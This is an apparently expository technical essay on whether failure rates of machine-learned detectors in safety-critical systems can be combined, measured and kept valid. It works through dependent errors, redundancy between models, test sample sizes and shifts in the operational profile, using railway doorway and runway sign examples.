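Each *e* is 0 or 1, but *q* can be anything in between. If noise and small movements cause the detector to miss a passenger in 30% of the photographs the camera might take of a scene, *q* is 0.3. Averaging *q* over all scenes, weighted by how often they occur, gives the same pfd as averaging *e* over all images, so exact repeatability doesn't affect how often the detector fails.

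Repeatability affects what engineers can do about a failure. If the train stores its images, an investigator can run them again, find the ones the detector got wrong and check whether a new version gets them right. Repeatability also means that a second attempt is useful only with a new photograph. How much a new photograph helps depends on whether the detector tends to get successive photographs wrong together.

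Sensitivity to tiny changes in the input makes an error hard to predict, but doesn't make it random. Computers generate "random" numbers with formulas, and anyone who knows the formula and the starting number can reproduce the sequence, even though it looks patternless. Similarly, an engineer with the exact pixels and a copy of the detector can work out the detector's answer in advance, but can't use a copy of a worn relay to find out when the original will fail.

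Sensitivity lets randomness in the image affect the detector's answer. Noise that would not change a more stable detector's answer can turn "blocked" into "clear". The camera produces the noise, but the detector is vulnerable to it because of how developers built it. This fits the weak claim behind the quasi-random treatment. It also fits ISO 21448, with the sensitivity as a performance insufficiency and the small change in the image as part of the triggering condition.

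Developers may not be able to remove the weakness entirely. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved that for any image classifier, small changes can alter the classification of nearly every image in all classes but one. In a square image *n* pixels wide, the number of pixels that have to change grows only in proportion to *n*, while the total number of pixels grows with *n*². The theorem does not show that a camera is likely to produce such changes.

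Developers can still try to make a detector stable under the changes it will meet in use, and the technical report recommends testing for this. In the video experiment by Shankar and colleagues, further training on video frames reduced the drop in accuracy for one type of network from 13.2 to 9.4 percentage points on one dataset, but hardly changed it on the other (15.0 to 15.1 points).

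## Can errors be combined as if they were independent?

Certifying a system usually means combining several failure probabilities, because the system may take many images, run several detectors or have another safeguard behind them. Engineers often do this with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the component failures that could cause it. They add the small probabilities when any one failure is enough to cause the event, as with the tank's sensor, controller and valve, and multiply them when several components must fail at once. For example, two relays that each fail on one demand in 1,000 should fail together on one in a million.

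Multiplying the relays' failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one relay's failure doesn't change the chance that the other fails. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that hardware designers felt able to assume this because they believed components fail mainly by degrading, each on its own, and not through a shared design fault. But two relays on the same overheated panel may still fail together, and engineers have to look for such shared causes separately.

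Misclassifications have shared causes much more often than random hardware failures do. A low sun that hides a passenger in one photograph is still there in the next, and two detectors trained on similar photographs may miss the same cases. Treating misclassifications as quasi-random gives them probabilities, but it doesn't justify multiplying those probabilities as if the errors were independent.

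### Twelve images of a runway sign

Pai analyzes an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A learned detector looks for "No Entry" signs in the video from a forward-facing camera, and the system warns the pilots when they approach a restricted area. The pilots should see the sign themselves, so the warning is an extra layer of protection and Pai rates its failure as minor. In aviation, a quantitative safety objective is the highest acceptable average probability of an event with a given severity. For a minor event, it is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

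The top event in Pai's fault tree is a malfunction of the warning. The events below it are malfunctions of the flight warning system and the braking controller, other random hardware failures, and failures of the sign detector, which feed into the controller. Pai follows aviation practice in leaving out logic errors in the conventional software, but departs from it by assigning a probability to the detector's insufficient performance, as if the detector were a hardware part. An earlier safety assessment set a limit of 4×10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. Pai assumes that a flight passes two such signs on average and halves this limit, so the system may miss a sign at most 2×10⁻⁴ times per taxi operation.

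The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (about 15 metres a second), and the detector must work from 85 metres away. The pilot's three-second reaction takes up about 46 metres and braking another 20, which leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The detector processes 12 images in that time. A fixed rule confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them, so the system misses the sign if the detector misses it in seven or more.

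Pai permits a miss rate of 0.1 per image and treats the 12 images as independent, like tosses of a biased coin. The number of misses *M* then follows a binomial distribution:

P(*M* ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, *m*) × 0.1ᵐ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵐ, for *m* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* images out of 12. There are 792 ways to get exactly seven misses, each with a probability of 5.9×10⁻⁸, and together they contribute 4.7×10⁻⁵. Eight misses add 3.2×10⁻⁶, and nine or more add about 2×10⁻⁷. The total is about 5×10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the objective allows. Pai finds that the miss rate per image could rise to about 0.124 before the system reached the limit.

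### The same miss rate with dependent images

Most of what makes a sign hard to recognise, such as faded paint or spray on the lens, doesn't change in 1.2 seconds. The calculation therefore needs repeating with misses clustered on particular signs and the average miss rate still at 0.1.

Suppose 1% of signs are so faded that the detector misses them in every image. To keep the average miss rate at 0.1, it must miss the other signs in about 9.1% of images. The failure probability is then about 2.7×10⁻⁵ per approach to one of those other signs, but every approach to a faded sign fails. The overall failure probability per approach is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000027, or about 10⁻², which is 50 times the objective.

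| How the misses fall (average miss rate always 0.1) | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every image | 5×10⁻⁵ | One quarter |
| Half of the signs have a miss rate of 0.02 and half 0.18 | 1×10⁻³ | 5 times |
| The detector misses 1% of signs in every image | 1×10⁻² | 50 times |
| All 12 images are hits or all 12 are misses | 0.1 | 500 times |
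| Either no misses or exactly seven | 0.17 | About 860 times |

In the second row, no sign is impossible to detect, and the images of any one sign are still independent of each other. The system fails its objective only because some signs are harder than others. The last row shows the worst possible case, where the average of 1.2 misses per approach comes from seven misses on 17% of approaches and none on the rest. At the other extreme, a detector that never missed more than six images on any approach would never fail. A miss rate of 0.1 per image is therefore compatible with any failure probability from 0 to 17%.

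The margin in the original calculation doesn't help much. If the detector always missed one sign in about 6,700 and the average miss rate stayed at 0.1, the system would be at its limit.

### Pai's defence of the calculation

Pai admits that the images fail the independence condition. They come in sequence from one scene, and a static detector's outputs depend only on the images, so the outputs are related too. He keeps the binomial model because he uses it to write requirements, not to check whether a detector meets them. He says developers must use dependent data for that check.

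This division of labour is reasonable because one of his requirements is the objective itself, that the probability of missing a sign must be below 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Testers who ran the detector on enough recorded approaches would find the faded signs.

The requirements on single images give no such protection. The detector that always misses 1% of signs meets both the limit of 0.1 on the miss rate and the matching requirement to find the sign in 90% of test images. If the aircraft maker passed only these requirements on to a supplier, the supplier could meet them all and still deliver a detector that fails 50 times as often as allowed.

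Another requirement covers the whole sequence and limits the proportion of misses among the 12 images to 0.187, which allows two misses but not three. Pai derives this limit from the same binomial model, as the average plus one standard deviation. If every approach had to meet the limit, it would exclude all the dangerous patterns in the table, but it would also reject the detector with independent misses, which misses three or more images on about 11% of approaches. The detector with the faded signs would pass if only the average over many approaches had to meet the limit.

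Pai also makes the bolder claim that random behaviour is the "tolerable worst-case". He reasons that a detector is at best always right and at worst always wrong. Random behaviour lies between the two, so he concludes that any systematic behaviour that meets the requirements also meets the objective.

These two extremes have different miss rates, 0 and 1, but the comparison should be between detectors that all miss the sign in 10% of images. Among those, random behaviour is close to the best case. Pai's conclusion is true if the requirements include the objective for whole approaches, but then it follows from that requirement alone. The conclusion is false if the requirements include only the rates for single images.

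Engineers could avoid the problem by setting and testing the requirement for each approach to a sign, much as Burton does with his sequences of *N* images. Each approach would then count as one trial, so a test set of 12,000 images might contain only 1,000 trials, or fewer if the camera filmed the same signs repeatedly.

### Why separately built models fail on the same inputs

Engineers often hope to get independent errors by using a second model from a different team. This idea is older than machine learning. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their answers.

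Eckhardt and Lee showed why separate development doesn't produce independent failures. They imagined choosing programs at random from all those that a population of programmers might write. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those programs that would fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee called this the intensity of coincident errors, and later researchers call it difficulty. With *w*(*x*) as the probability of each input in use, the chance that one randomly chosen program fails is the average difficulty,

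Σ *w*(*x*) *θ*(*x*),

and the chance that two of them fail on the same input is the average of the squared difficulty,

Σ *w*(*x*) *θ*(*x*)².

Independence would require the second number to equal the square of the first. The second number exceeds that square by the variance of *θ*, which is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. If some of these inputs are harder than others, failures are dependent, even if the teams never talk to each other, copy each other or make the same kind of mistake.

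Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one set of conditions each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and under another, equally likely set the chance is 0.6. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but the probability that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give.

The effect is much larger for rare failures. Suppose the railway buys two doorway detectors from separate suppliers and both process the same image. Take the error rates of the original detector as difficulties, so that a backlit image fools 9% of the detectors that suppliers might build and any other image fools about 0.01%. Backlit images are 1% of the total, so both detectors are wrong with a probability of

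0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 8×10⁻⁵.

Multiplying the overall error rates gives 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶, which is about 80 times too low. The second detector is still worth having because it cuts the rate of undetected errors to about a twelfth, though an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a thousandth.

Even 8×10⁻⁵ may be too low, because some backlit images are probably harder to classify than others. If each detector failed on none of the images in one half and 18% of those in the other, its error rate would be unchanged, but the two detectors would fail together twice as often.

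The formula gives an average over all the pairs of detectors the railway might buy. One pair might have no misclassified images in common, and another might share nearly all of them. Once the railway has bought its two static detectors, the overlap between their errors is fixed, just as each detector's own errors are.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how often larger groups of programs would fail. They had no data on difficulty, so they assumed a distribution in which no program failed on 99% of inputs and 10% of programs failed on the hardest ones. A majority vote of five programs then failed about 100 times less often than one program. If failures had been independent, it would have failed more than 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ took 17 programs, instead of five under independence. If more than half of the population of programs fails on an input,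 adding programs makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

### How much real models overlap

Gottschalk and colleagues put the same point in terms of correlation. In Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, they consider two networks that each have a small failure probability *p*. If the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, both fail with a probability of roughly

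*ρp* + *p*².

Even a correlation of *ρ* = 0.01 limits the benefit of the second network to a factor of about 100, however small *p* is. For the two doorway detectors, *ρ* is about 0.08.

They measured far higher correlations in small networks that recognised handwritten letters or everyday objects. When two networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images lowered this to between 0.57 and 0.66, but changing a network's design or how its starting parameters were chosen made almost no difference. If a network rarely fails, adding a second whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with its own would prevent only about 40% of its failures. Gottschalk and colleagues could train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but this made the networks less accurate.

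Those were toy problems, but recent experiments with larger systems also find shared errors. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector, which uses laser pulses, on the same 187,544 objects from road scenes. The two sensors work on different physical principles. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared camera detectors in a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) compared two language models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the same 4,264 items.

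| Pair of models | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar, all objects (Cao and colleagues) | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Camera and lidar, objects within 10 metres (Cao and colleagues) | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Two camera detectors from the YOLO family (Nagao and Machida) | At most 3.6% | 14.5% |
| Two camera detectors of different design, FCOS and SSD (Nagao and Machida) | At most 3.9% | 7.1% |
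| Two language models (*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*) | 1.1% | 6.6% |

The figures that assume independence for the road and simulator experiments come from multiplying the error rates implied by the published results. Every pair shares more errors than it would if the errors were independent, but the excess varies a lot. Pairs with different designs share fewer errors than pairs with similar ones. Distance makes the task harder for both camera and lidar, but the excess remains within each distance band that Cao and colleagues report, so distance can't fully explain it.

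The error rates in these experiments are far too high for a safety function, which limits what the experiments show about good detectors. If two models are each wrong on 40% of objects, they can both be wrong at most 2.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. That limit rises to 1,000 times if each model is wrong on only one input in 1,000. The modest ratios in the camera and lidar experiment are therefore no reason to expect modest ratios from a much better pair.

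Each added model helps less than the one before. In the simulator, one detector was wrong on 19.4% of detections, and all five detectors that Nagao and Machida combined were wrong on 4.4%. If five detectors with error rates near 20% made errors independently, all five would be wrong on about 0.03%. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten kinds of model to identify crops and other land cover in aerial images, five times each with different random seeds. All 50 models misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels. In one set of ten models, the same confusion between two classes accounted for 83% of the wrong answers on the pixels that all ten missed.

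### Difficult inputs and shared habits

Models could share errors because some inputs are difficult for anyone, or because developers build and train the models in similar ways. The difference matters because developers can change how they build a model but can't recover information that an input doesn't contain.

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, found that five kinds of neural network all misclassified some of the same skin lesion images, significantly more than chance would produce. They showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, 190 difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnoses was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. Some of the difficult images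 were out of focus.

This problem would also affect Pai's aircraft. The pilots are the main safeguard and the detector is the backup, but glare or faded paint could hide a sign from both. Multiplying the pilots' error rate by the detector's would therefore be the same mistake as multiplying the error rates of two detectors.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) gives a contrary example, in which three commercial-style systems for recognising facial emotions shared errors on pictures that the researchers labelled without difficulty. Those failures probably come from something the systems have in common.

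Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for such common factors in more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Developers who replace both models in a pair with more accurate ones may therefore lose some of the diversity they were relying on.

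Errors are especially hard for a safety system to catch when its detectors give the same wrong answer. If two detectors checking a train doorway disagree, the train can wait, but if both wrongly report that the doorway is clear, comparing their answers reveals no problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

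### What a second safeguard can still add

Redundancy can still help when errors are dependent, but it helps less. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. In the new experiment, AI coding agents wrote 48 versions in three programming languages. In a million random test cases, two or more versions failed together on 429, compared with about 115 that would be expected if the versions failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

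Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote within every possible group of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million for one version to 131 for three, and 68% of the trios didn't fail at all. If every version had failed independently at the average rate, a trio would have failed less than once in a million cases. Voting helped, but multiplying the probabilities would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

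Low overlap between models' errors doesn't guarantee a large gain from combining them either. *FailBench* (2026) tests models that judge whether a robot has completed its task. The best models mostly erred on different examples, yet combining the top three raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.78.

A better approach is to choose a second safeguard that has trouble with different inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI systems that write software and others that check it, gives each role its own difficulty function. If *b*(*x*) and *t*(*x*) are the two difficulties, the chance that both fail is

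(average of *b*) × (average of *t*) + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both safeguards, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. It is zero if every input is equally hard for at least one of them. Multiplying the failure probabilities is therefore legitimate in some cases, but the engineer has to justify it from how the safeguards work.

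The train's pressure-sensitive door edge doesn't depend on light, so backlight wouldn't cause both it and the doorway detector to fail. If the edge failed to detect one obstruction in 1,000, whatever the camera image showed, the chance of both failing would be the product of their failure probabilities. But a thin strap caught in the door might cause both to fail, since it could be too small to show clearly on camera and too soft to press on the edge.

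Testing can also make two safeguards more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the effect of debugging several versions of a program. Each version becomes more reliable, but the versions may become less diverse. If the railway's two suppliers both corrected their detectors using the same collection of difficult photographs, both detectors' remaining errors would tend to be on the kinds of image missing from that collection.

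It is also hard to prove that two models are nearly independent. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many test images it would take to show that the correlation was low enough for multiplying the models' error rates to be roughly right. Even if the true correlation were zero, it would take about as many images as testing the combined system directly.

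## Can a failure rate be measured, and does it stay valid?

Engineers who test a whole system directly don't have to assume that its parts fail independently. But a lower target failure rate requires more tests, and the result holds only while the system receives the kinds of input that the tests represented.

### How many tests a target takes

Suppose testers draw *n* demands at random from the operational profile and the system handles all of them correctly. If its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. Since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05, a system with a pfd of 3/*n* or more would handle all *n* demands correctly less than 5% of the time. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the pfd is below 3/*n*.

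A target of 10⁻⁴ therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, and a target of 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million. An annex to IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, applies the same arithmetic to software that already exists when a project begins. At 95% confidence it works out as follows:

| SIL | Failure-free demands (low demand) | Failure-free hours (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
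| 1 | 300 | 3 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 3 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

These figures correspond to the strict end of each band. SIL 2 permits any pfd below 10⁻², which 300 demands without a failure would demonstrate, but the annex lists 3,000. Developers don't have to follow the annex, and *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes its guidance as sparse and sometimes misleading.

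The doorway detector shows how slowly demands can arrive. The line has 1,000 departures a day, but someone is in the way on only 20 of them. If each of those 20 counts as a demand, the railway needs 1,500 days to collect 30,000 demands.

Passing such a test is also difficult. A detector whose pfd is exactly 10⁻⁴ has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 demands without a failure. Even a detector ten times better passes only 74% of the time.

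Daniels and Tudor say that testers who observe a failure must start again, but that is true only if they repair the software. If they leave it alone, they can count the failure. A test of about 47,000 demands with one failure supports the same claim as a test of 30,000 with none. If the doorway detector made 100 errors in 100,000 randomly chosen departures, its testers could say with 95% confidence that its error rate was below about 0.12%. Error rates of that size are easy to measure, but it is difficult to show that a rate is very low.

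### Pai's sample size for runway signs

Pai calculates how many test images the runway sign detector needs. He requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image in testing, and his binomial model puts the system at its safety limit when the true rate is 0.124. The test therefore has to be precise enough to tell these two rates apart. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about how far an average over a sample can stray from the true average:

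*η* ≥ (1 / 2*ε*²) × ln(2/*δ*).

- *η* is the number of independent test images.
- *ε* is the tolerance, meaning the largest acceptable gap between the measured error rate and the true one. Pai uses half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1, which is 0.012.
- *δ* is the highest acceptable probability that the gap is larger than the tolerance. Pai chooses 10⁻³ with the size of the safety objective in mind.
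- ln is the natural logarithm.

The first factor is about 3,472 and the second about 7.6, so the test needs 26,393 images. Halving the tolerance would quadruple this number.

Pai calls the figure a pessimistic worst case, because the inequality holds for any distribution of the data. He suggests approximating the binomial distribution with a normal one, which would reduce the figure to about 6,800 if the true miss rate is 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of images needed by an especially large factor when the rate is low. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and the same *δ*, it requires about 380 million images, whereas 69,000 failure-free demands are enough to show with 99.9% confidence that a pfd is below 10⁻⁴.

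The images also have to be independent, which the 12 images from a single approach are not. The calculation covers only the miss rate per image. To show directly that the system misses a sign on fewer than 2 in 10,000 approaches, testers would need about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign.

### The limits described in 1993

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose allowed probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

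Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also tried reliability growth models, which use a program's failures and repairs so far to predict its later reliability. For one experimental program, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

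*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. By the same rule, an even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours requires first observing 10⁹ failure-free hours.

Evidence from earlier projects gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a company's development method has produced a good enough program on all of its *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, so the next program has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much running time raised the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold.

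Littlewood and Strigini think it would be unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets where engineers treat the other risks numerically. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that it never needs extremely reliable software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry took this approach by not letting anyone assume a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, which is a level that testing can demonstrate.

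### Later answers to the 1993 limits

Butler and Finelli described one exception themselves. If a system receives an input only once a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testers could expect to reach the target in 16 days. For a system that receives ten inputs a second, the same target takes over a million years. Butler and Finelli set this exception aside because flight controls need at least ten inputs a second.

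An image detector is closer to the exception, since developers can run stored photographs through it far faster than trains depart. At 100 images a second, one computer would process 300 million in about five weeks. The bottleneck is then collecting 300 million independent photographs and labelling them correctly. Kläs and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the labels in their stop sign test may be wrong, and each wrong label may hide a dangerous miss, the component must miss fewer than 64 of the 100,000 signs instead of fewer than 149. For a target failure rate of 10⁻⁴, that rate of labelling errors would be ten times the target itself.

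Researchers also disagree about whether software runs count as independent trials. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that overflows. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, so its clean record can't be used to predict the next run. Ladkin replied that their examples don't meet the conditions for statistics based on independent trials. Daniels and Tudor's objection is weaker for a static detector that processes one image at a time, because its answer doesn't depend on earlier images. They also accept that the assumption of independence may hold for a simple interlock with no memory.

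They also describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for about four years without failing, then failed on the next leap day. This example does carry over to classifiers. A doorway detector tested from April to October may first have to work in snow after it enters service.

Zhao and colleagues answer the Bayesian argument with Conservative Bayesian Inference. Suppose development evidence makes an assessor 90% confident that a network's pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, and the network then handles 1,000 demands without a failure. Even under the least favourable beliefs that fit this evidence, there is an 88% chance that it handles the next 1,000 without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini's uninformed observer would say about 50%. However, the assessor could have claimed 81% before the test, so most of the assurance comes from the initial belief.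 The method still depends on strong prior beliefs, as Littlewood and Strigini had said very strong claims must, but it makes that dependence explicit.

Daniels and Tudor answer differently, based on aviation's service record. When they wrote in 2022, engineers had been developing airborne software under the rigorous standard DO-178B and its successor for nearly 30 years. Nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to such software failing to implement its requirements correctly. This suggests that developers can achieve very low failure rates without being able to measure them in advance. But those programs had written requirements that reviewers could check against the code, so the record doesn't transfer easily to a trained detector.

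### Why more images may not help

These calculations all assume that the test images are a random sample from the operational profile. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that this is usually false. Dataset builders typically choose some classes, decide how many images they want of each, and fill the quotas from search engines or their own cameras, so pictures that are easy to find or take are more likely to be included.

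They use a formula from survey statistics for the average squared gap between measured and true accuracy:

E[*ρ*²] × ((*N* − 1)/*n*) × (1 − *n*/*N*) × *σ*².

Here *N* is the number of possible images and *n* the number in the test. The correlation *ρ* describes whether images that the model gets right are more likely to be in the test, and E[*ρ*²] is the average of its square. The variance *σ*² measures how much the model's correctness varies between images and is at most ¼. In a random sample *ρ* is close to zero, and the gap shrinks as *n* grows.

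A biased sample has no such guarantee. Even if testers used half of all possible images, a *ρ* of 0.1 would make their estimate no more accurate than one from 100 random images. In the worst case, a non-random test on up to half of all images guarantees no more accuracy than a single random image. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was as accurate as a random sample of ten.

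If the photographers collecting images for the doorway detector only work under cloudy skies, they never collect a backlit image. They will measure an error rate of about 0.01%, whether they take 10,000 photographs or ten million, while the true rate on the line is 0.1%.

Goldman and Tsotsos go too far when they conclude that getting within five percentage points takes half of all possible images. They assume the correlation *ρ* stays at 0.1, but by a limit they quote themselves, it can't exceed about 0.000003 for a billion images out of 10²⁰. The formula shows only that a huge test set can give a badly wrong estimate.

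They also describe a case where random sampling is realistic. A hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in a year and treat them as a random sample of its future X-rays, provided the X-rays don't change much from year to year. A railway could do the same by running the detector in the background and storing the image from every departure. This would avoid the photographers' bias, but the result would apply only to that line, as the hospital's applies only to that hospital.

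### The same detector on a sunnier line

Let *b* be the share of images that are backlit. The doorway detector is wrong on 9% of these and about 0.01% of the rest, so its error rate is

0.09*b* + 0.0001(1 − *b*).

If the railway moves the detector from the original line, where *b* is 1%, to a line where *b* is 20%, the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.8%, although nobody has changed the model.

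A confidence interval does not account for this, because it covers only sampling error and assumes that the profile stays the same. A million random images from the original line would determine the error rate to within about 0.006 percentage points, but the move raises that rate by 1.7 points.

The operational profile can also change without a move, for example if the railway fells the trees beside a platform or changes the timetable so that more trains leave at sunset. Daniels and Tudor mention the Ariane 5 rocket as an example from conventional software, where a change in operational profile from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour. They conclude that a software failure rate holds only for the tested version, on the same hardware and with an identical profile.

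### Why hardware rates transfer more easily

The failure rate of a relay or chip also changes with its surroundings, but engineers can often calculate by how much. Many ageing processes follow the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate is proportional to

e^(−*E*/*kT*),

where *T* is the absolute temperature, *k* is a physical constant and *E* is the energy barrier that the process has to overcome. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, a component ages nearly five times as fast at 60°C as at 40°C. An engineer who knows the failure rate at one temperature can therefore estimate it at another, and can run components hot for a few months to learn about years of normal use.

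Goldman and Tsotsos explain that such accelerated tests only work when engineers understand why the product fails. A vision model probably has many interacting failure mechanisms, and testers find them using the same biased images they want to avoid. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about software in general. It fails because of particular combinations of events, not too much of some measurable stress, so engineers can't build in a safety margin as they would for a bridge. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

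Some conditions do act on a detector like a stress. The haze tests that Hawkins describes, for example, could produce a curve of performance against haze. But that curve wouldn't show how the detector performs in glare, or in haze and glare together.

### Errors that concentrate in subgroups

A change of profile affects the error rate most when errors are concentrated in one kind of input. If the doorway detector were wrong on 0.1% of backlit images and 0.1% of all others, its error rate would be 0.1% on every line, however sunny.

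Errors cluster in practice. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues compared were both wrong six times as often on objects at all distances as on objects within 10 metres, so their error rate will be higher in a car that more often meets distant objects. Goldman and Tsotsos cite research in which gender classifiers did much better on the faces of lighter-skinned men than on those of darker-skinned women. Faults in conventional software cluster too. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis of a numerical library in which typically 80% of the components had no defects.

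An average can hide such a cluster. Goldman and Tsotsos imagine a population that is 99% group A and 1% group B, and a model that is always right about A and always wrong about B. Its 1% error rate is well within a 5% limit. If B grew to 10% of users, the error rate would be 10%, twice the limit.

When failures are concentrated in subgroups, engineers can also estimate the failure rate for a new profile by measuring each subgroup separately and recombining the results, a method statisticians call post-stratification. The formula for the doorway detector is an example. An engineer who knew that 20% of images on the new line were backlit could have used it to predict the 1.8% rate before the move.

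The method needs reliable figures for the size of each subgroup. It also requires the error rate within each subgroup to stay the same, which is harder to ensure. Suppose half of the backlit images are easy and the detector gets them all right, while it fails on 18% of the harder half. If the new line's backlit images are all of the easy kind, its overall error rate will be about 0.01%, and if they are all of the hard kind, it will be 3.6%. The engineer could split the subgroup again, but every split requires more data. To show a rate below 10⁻⁴ for backlit images alone, testers need about 30,000 of them without an error. The original line produces ten a day, so collecting them there would take about eight years.

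A rougher bound doesn't require subgroup error rates. If no input becomes more than *r* times as common as before, the overall error rate can grow by at most a factor of *r*, because every term in the pfd formula grows by at most that factor. Backlit images became 20 times as common on the new line, so the overall error rate there could be at most 2%, which is close to the actual 1.8%.

The bound doesn't hold for inputs that have never occurred before, such as the first snow, because no finite *r* covers them. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails on such inputs, which is safe but quickly uses up the permitted failures. Zhao and colleagues use a Bayesian method that assumes a constant profile, but they point to research on handling changes conservatively, which engineers could add to the method.

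### Keeping a rate valid in service

Kläs and colleagues show how checks during operation can enter the calculation. For the stop sign component, with its target of 0.002, they work out the highest failure rate that they could accept in testing as they take more factors into account:

| Factor added to the calculation | Highest acceptable failure rate in tests |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 |
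| The car is outside the intended conditions in 0.05% of uses | 0.0015 |
| A monitor flags at least 30% of dangerous misses | 0.0021 |
| GPS detects 99% of trips outside Germany, which make up half of the out-of-scope uses | 0.0025 |
| Up to 0.1% of test labels are wrong | 0.0015 |

The 30% comes from a made-up test in which the monitor caught 85 of 200 dangerous misses, or 42.5%. Kläs and colleagues get the smaller figure by using the lower end of a confidence interval.

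Kläs and colleagues recommend using more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defence and leaving them out of the calculation. Developers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm on familiar images, but they can't measure how much it misses because they have no representative collection of everything unfamiliar. The system's response to an alarm also matters. Goldman and Tsotsos note that a car on a motorway can't switch off its perception while the images look strange, whereas a train at a platform can wait for staff to check the doorway.

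Kläs and colleagues let the share of out-of-scope uses grow over time, as authorities redesign signs and streets change, so the failure rate is valid only for a limited time. If testing supports a rate of 0.001 and the out-of-scope share starts at zero and grows by 0.0005 a year, the component reaches its limit of 0.002 after about two years. Pai similarly says that engineers who express a failure probability should consider how long they expect the input distribution to stay stable.

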